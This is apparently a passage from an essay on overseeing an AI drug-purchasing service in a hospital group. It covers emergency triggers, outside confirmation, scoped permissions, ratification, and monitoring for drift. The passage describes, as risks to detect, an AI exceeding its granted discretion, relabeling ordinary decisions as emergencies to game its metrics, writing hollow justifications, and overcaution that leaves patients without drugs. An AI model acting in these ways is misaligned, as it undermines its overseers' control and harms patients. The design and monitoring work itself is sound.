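The trigger should be one that people can check, such as "less than three days' stock of a listed critical drug, and no confirmed delivery before it runs out". A trigger such as "urgent clinical need" would cover almost any purchase. The reviewers should also ask when the service could first have known about the shortage, since it can create an emergency by letting stock run down.

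Confirmation by an outsider works best if the service has no emergency powers until it receives that confirmation. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) argues that accounts with permanent emergency privileges often contribute to the incidents they are supposed to fix, because an attacker who takes over such an account gets its privileges too. It recommends that accounts only be able to request temporary access, that several people approve the request, and that the security team get an immediate alert.

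Software can enforce the limits on scope and time. In *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026), an emergency request opens records only after the system checks the evidence of an emergency and issues a signed token. The token specifies which records the doctor may see and for how long, and a separate component enforces those limits. The hospital group's payment system could reject any emergency order without a signed permission that specifies the drug, the maximum quantity and the end time.

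In the later review, neither the supply service nor the person who confirmed the trigger should be able to ratify the purchase. The software in *A Patient-Centric Blockchain Framework for Secure Electronic Health Record Management* (2025) does not separate these roles. It names two physicians for each emergency access and requires a confirmation within a set time after the access expires, but either physician can give it, including the one who asked for the record.

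### The antibiotic shortage, step by step

When the manufacturer announces its recall, the hospitals have 100 usable vials and use 40 a day, so they will run out in two and a half days.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday, 18:00 | The recall leaves 100 vials, enough until Monday at 6:00 |
| Friday, 18:20 | The service asks the directors for their positions and the board for a ruling |
| Friday, 18:50 | The medical director wants 1,200 vials from a second supplier at $90 each; the finance director refuses to pay more than the usual $30 |
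| Friday, 19:10 | The duty pharmacist counts the stock, calls the manufacturer and confirms the trigger |
| Saturday, 11:30 | With no ruling yet, the service orders 175 vials, half an hour before the last time to order for Sunday |
| Wednesday, 9:00 | The permission expires and the board meets to review the order |

The duty pharmacist works for the hospital group and takes no orders from the service. The pharmacist's confirmation establishes that the trigger has occurred, but it is not a ruling on the directors' dispute, so the purchase still counts as a decision made before a ruling and is labeled as an emergency.

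The size of the order depends on how long the principals need. The board meets on Wednesday at 9:00, and anything it orders then will arrive a day later. The hospitals will use 225 vials in the 5.625 days from Friday evening to Thursday morning. The mandate also allows a safety margin of one day's use, so after subtracting the 100 vials in stock, the service needs 165 more. The supplier sells boxes of 25, so the service buys seven boxes for $15,750.

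Before ordering, the service should try anything that would avoid taking a side, such as borrowing vials from another hospital group. In this case, the recall has also affected neighboring hospital groups. The service also waits until almost the last safe moment to give the board time to rule first.

The service used granted discretion when it ordered the 175 vials, because the mandate had given it this power in advance. If it had bought all 1,200 vials, as the medical director wanted, buying the other 1,025 would have been taken discretion, even though the emergency was real. So would placing an order on Wednesday afternoon, after the permission had expired, unless the board had authorized it.

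At its meeting, the board decides whether to ratify the order and, separately, how many more vials to buy. If the board refuses, the refusal stays in the log, and the principals should say which condition failed so that the service can apply the rule correctly next time.

### Keeping emergencies in the count

The evaluator should report emergency decisions on their own line and never delete them. In this example, an emergency in one month produces 40 extra disputes.

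| Month | Type of dispute | Disputes | Taken before a ruling | Act-without-ruling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Ordinary | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| During | Ordinary | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| During | Emergency | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| After | Ordinary | 100 | 28 | 28% |

The separate lines show that the service handled ordinary disputes in the middle month as it had before. A combined rate for that month would be 50 of 130, or 38%, which would look like a sharp change in behavior.

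Reporting ordinary and emergency disputes on separate lines also exposes mislabeling. Suppose 10 of the 18 ordinary decisions taken before a ruling that month had been labeled emergencies. The ordinary rate would have fallen from 20% (18 of 90) to 10% (8 of 80). Nobody would notice the relabeling if the evaluator deleted emergencies from the report. With both lines included, the report would show emergency disputes rising from 40 to 50, and an auditor could check whether each one had a confirmed trigger.

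Three further measures track the emergencies themselves. The first is how often the service obtains a declaration. The evaluator should count declarations rather than purchases, since one shortage can lead to dozens of orders. If declarations have averaged four a year, nine or more in a year would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Real emergencies might still have become more frequent, so the evaluator should compare the increase with an outside record, such as a regulator's list of drug shortages.

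Another measure is the fraction of emergency actions that the principals ratify. Actions that nobody has reviewed by the deadline should count as unratified. Otherwise, if a board reviews 5 of 20 emergency orders and approves all 5, the fraction would be 100%.

The remaining measure is whether the act-without-ruling rate for ordinary disputes returns to its earlier level once the emergency ends. In the table, it rises to 28% in the month after. Those 28 early decisions are below the single-month alarm limit of 32, and one month is weak evidence. If the same rates held for three months on each side, the evaluator would compare 60 of 300 disputes before the emergency with 84 of 300 after it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one of every 40 comparisons. If the rise did last, the service may have learned during the emergency that it could buy without waiting, or the board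 may have got used to letting it.

### When exceptions become routine

Hospitals' experience with break-the-glass access shows how an exception can become routine. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined access logs from a hospital whose record system relied heavily on overrides. They found that staff used the overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. They also concluded that auditing the log for misuse was not feasible, because it was huge and many of the recorded reasons were standard phrases or lacked detail.

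*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis on access to electronic patient records, gives later figures from Norway, taken from Røstad's analysis of one month at eight hospitals. Staff used a general override 54,096 times, which was 17% of all record views, and the stricter emergency override only 67 times. The thesis gives the emergency figure as 0.07% of views, which must be based on a different total, but emergency access was rare either way. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) points out that broad access of the general kind produces so much data that it is hard to work out by hand which uses were legitimate.

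Most of these overrides were probably not snooping. Care is hard to predict, so the general override exists for legitimate work that the access rules don't anticipate, such as answering a call from a former patient. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Røstad's doctoral thesis, concludes that access rules should follow the process of care more closely. Røstad and Edsberg also found that the informative reasons in the log described needs that ordinary access could have met. Similarly, if the supply service declares an emergency every time a public holiday delays deliveries, the remedy is to add a rule for public holidays.

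The Norwegian figures also support keeping ordinary exceptions apart from emergencies. With a single override for both, the 67 emergencies would have been hard to find among more than 54,000 other entries. However, the emergency override may have stayed rare only because the general one was easier to use. The group should watch both counts, in case tighter emergency rules move purchases into another category.

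Requiring a reason is of little use if people give one without thinking. Hystad reports that at another hospital, where overrides made up about 15% of opened documents, a third of the heaviest users did not deliberately choose the reason they gave. When researchers interviewed 17 frequent users, about half called the override irritating and the rest said you get used to it. An AI can easily write a fluent reason for every purchase, so the supply service's stated reasons are even weaker evidence. The pharmacist's stock count is better evidence because the service did not write it.

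A warning can make some people reconsider. *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare* (Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, 2010) describes a Portuguese hospital that allowed only 11 doctors to open reports containing genetic information. Other doctors saw a warning and could continue if they gave a reason. Their superiors received a weekly summary. Over 15 weeks, these doctors made 385 attempts, continuing in 208 (54%) and turning back in 177 (46%). The most common reason they gave was urgency, which the researchers considered too vague.

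The study can't show how many of the 177 had needed the report. Some users may have mistaken the warning for a software fault and tried several times, which would inflate the number of attempts. A warning that works by reminding doctors of the consequences may do little to deter an AI service with no career to protect, so the supply service needs a person who can refuse.

An evaluator can also find misuse by comparing users with one another. *Behavior analysis in the medical sector* (2018) applied this method to the override log of the Academic Medical Center, a large Dutch hospital. The researchers divided users into groups, built simple histograms of each user's and each group's behavior, and measured how far individuals differed from their peers. Experts at the hospital found the results useful and easy to understand. But the method can't detect a habit the whole group shares, because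 it only flags users who differ from their peers. The supply service may have no peers in its own hospital group, in which case the evaluator could compare its declarations with those of similar services at other hospital groups, or with its own earlier record.

### Whether governments give emergency powers back

US federal agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they issue a final one. They can skip this step if they find "good cause", meaning that it would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined major rules, which typically have an economic effect of at least $100 million a year. Agencies issued 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, and GAO identified 128 that had no prior proposal. Of these, 116 were interim final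 rules, which agencies put into effect before inviting comments. Agencies cited good cause for 82 (71%) of the interim final rules.

Agencies expedited 55 major rules in response to COVID-19 and cited good cause for 41 of them, half of all the good-cause cases in the 12 years. In years without a pandemic, they issued between 2 and 10 major rules without a proposal, and GAO found that their use of the exception returned to more typical levels after 2021. An emergency can therefore cause a large but temporary increase in exceptional action.

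This is encouraging evidence of a return to the earlier level, but it doesn't show that either level was right. GAO did not judge whether agencies had used the exception appropriately. Agencies tend not to distinguish precisely between the three permitted reasons, and 52 of the 82 rules cited more than one. Some cases were not sudden emergencies. In 2013, for example, the Department of Education cited good cause because it could not finish the normal process before changes made by a 2012 law took effect. Similarly, the supply service should not treat the end of a contract as an emergency when everyone has known the date for a year.

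The agency also makes the finding of good cause itself, without the outside confirmation that the supply service would need. By contrast, Congress told the Small Business Administration to issue rules on pandemic loans without the usual notice. That was granted discretion, in the terms used here, and an evaluator should count such cases separately from those where an agency excused itself.

Agencies invited comments afterwards on 99% of the interim rules that GAO reviewed, up from 63% of comparable rules in its 2012 report. An invitation to comment is weaker than ratification because the rule can stay in force without the public's approval.

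The definition of an emergency must stay fixed for counts to be comparable. An earlier GAO review found that agencies had published no proposal for about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010. The later review covered only interim and direct final rules, so its lower figure of 128 rules, or 11% of the total, may not reflect a real fall. If the hospital group narrows its definition halfway through the year, its emergency declarations may seem to fall in the same way.

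International organizations have a more mixed record. *International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) describes how the UN Security Council, the World Health Organization and the European Union stretched the limits of their powers during crises. Their authority grew suddenly, whereas a cumulative chart is designed to detect gradual growth. Kreuder-Sonnen's book *Emergency powers of international organizations* uses six case studies to examine what happened afterward.

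Two of the outcomes concern the Security Council. According to E-International Relations' *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, a summary of the book, the Council met resistance when it began to make law for all countries, but it used that precedent to do the same in other fields until the practice became normal. Kreuder-Sonnen calls this a ratchet. In the other case, opponents of the Council's blacklists of suspected terrorists won better procedural rights for the people listed after years of political and legal struggle, which Kreuder-Sonnen calls a rollback. A few chosen cases can't show how often each outcome occurs, but they show that emergency powers don't always shrink by themselves.

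The ratchet is a reason to reject "as in the November shortage" as the supply service's authority for a new purchase, even if the board ratified the November order. Because the rollback depended on opponents who kept objecting, either director should be able to demand a review of any emergency purchase without the other's consent. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, in *Securitization and emergency governance in global health*, also warn that emergency powers can make it easier to treat further issues as emergencies. If this happened, an evaluator would see emergency declarations become more frequent after the first successful one.

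### Why only one alarm in four is real

Even with emergencies on a separate line, most alarms can be false if real drift is rare. Suppose taken discretion is drifting upwards in 2% of months, and the alarm goes off in 80% of those months and 5% of the others. About three-quarters of alarms would then be false. A single well-set chart would have a lower false alarm rate, but a group that runs many charts or wants early warning could easily reach 5%.

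| Out of 1,000 months | Months | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With drift | 20 | 16 |
| Without drift | 980 | 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | 65 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms, about 25%, are real. The alarm catches 80% of drift, but clean months are 49 times as common as months with drift, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

The result would be worse if emergencies were still mixed in. Suppose a tenth of the clean months contain an emergency and the alarm goes off in 60% of those. False alarms would rise from 49 to about 103, and only about 13% of alarms would be real.

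A one-in-four chance that the service has changed justifies further investigation but not a severe restriction. If the board limited the service's powers after every alarm, it would be restricting an unchanged service three-quarters of the time, and patients might wait longer for drugs. The board should start with a small response and strengthen it as evidence accumulates.

The evaluator could start with a query, taking an hour or two, to check whether the board ruled more slowly that month, whether the mix of disputes changed and whether anyone updated the software. Suppose this clears 39 of the 49 false alarms and wrongly clears 1 of the 16 real ones. Of the 25 alarms left, 15 are real, or 60%. That is enough to justify a full review, in which someone outside the service reads the directors' original messages for every decision made before a ruling. If each review takes two days, the query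 cuts the total review time from 130 days to 50.

If the review confirms the drift, the board can impose a temporary limit, such as holding all disputed purchases above $10,000 until it rules on them. The limit should expire after 30 days unless the principals renew it, and should leave the emergency rule in force. A breach of an absolute limit, such as the ban on irreversible purchases above $100,000 without a ruling, should still suspend that power immediately.

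Oslo University Hospital tested a similar way of narrowing down suspicious cases. Hystad describes a pilot in which software scored about 7.3 million record look-ups for unusual patterns. It gave 150 of them especially high scores, and clinic managers took 29 of those further. The scoring reduced the look-ups from far more than anyone could read to a number that managers could consider. The results don't show whether the 29 were misuse, or how much misuse the software missed.

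Separate evidence can raise the probability that an alarm is real much more than a closer look at the same figures can. In the example, an alarm is 16 times as likely in a month with drift as in a month without it (80% versus 5%). If a second test were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to the first test's, alarms from both would mean an 84% chance of drift. Replaying old disputes might provide such a test, but a second chart based on the same log would not, because one labeling error could trigger false alarms on both charts.

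### The cost of waiting too long

A service that never acted before a ruling would score perfectly on the act-without-ruling rate, but it would have harmed patients in the antibiotic shortage. If it had waited for Wednesday's meeting, the new vials would have arrived on Thursday at 9:00, 75 hours after the stock ran out. At 40 vials a day, the hospitals would have been 125 vials short. If each patient needs four vials a day, ten patients would have gone without the drug for just over three days.

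Buying unnecessarily would have cost much less. If the manufacturer had unexpectedly replaced the recalled vials on Sunday, the hospitals would still have used the 175 extra ones eventually, so the loss would have been the extra $60 per vial, or $10,500. If the principals value the harm from running out at $210,000, the order is worth placing when the chance of running out is above 5%, since 5% of $210,000 is $10,500. The medical director's 1,200 vials would cost an extra $72,000, so the chance would have to be above 34%. The service can therefore act on weaker evidence when the order is smaller.

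The principals should set the value of the harm themselves before the emergency. A service that estimated it during a shortage could justify almost any purchase by choosing a high enough figure. The calculation also leaves out the harm of losing control, so the other conditions still apply when the calculation supports buying.

Hospital record systems usually err on the side of access. Hystad, citing Røstad, contrasts them with other safety-critical systems, where the rule is to refuse access when in doubt. Too much restriction can hinder staff. In one Norwegian survey of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, 26.5% said missing access rights had prevented them from doing parts of their work.

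Monitoring can also make people too cautious. In the same survey, 5.1% said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the system would log their access. In another survey, of 264 health workers, 14.7% agreed at least partly that logging had kept them from reading such information. The supply service does not fear a reprimand, but its developers could make it too cautious by training or instructing it to keep its act-without-ruling rate low.

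The evaluator should therefore count missed emergencies as well as declared ones. Stock records show every time a critical drug fell below three days' supply with no delivery on the way. If that happened ten times in a year and the service asked for confirmation only seven of those times, it missed three emergencies, even if a late delivery prevented harm to patients.

Confirmation can also fail because people don't respond in time. Suppose two people are on duty and each independently has a 90% chance of responding in time. The service gets the responses it needs in 81% of emergencies if both must approve, but in 99% if either can. The group could require one approval for small purchases and two for large ones.

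For the remaining 1%, the mandate could allow a small order that the board can still cancel, or a transfer of stock between the group's own hospitals. The log should mark these cases as unconfirmed emergencies. If they become more common, the group should first check its duty rota, since the people on call may have stopped answering.
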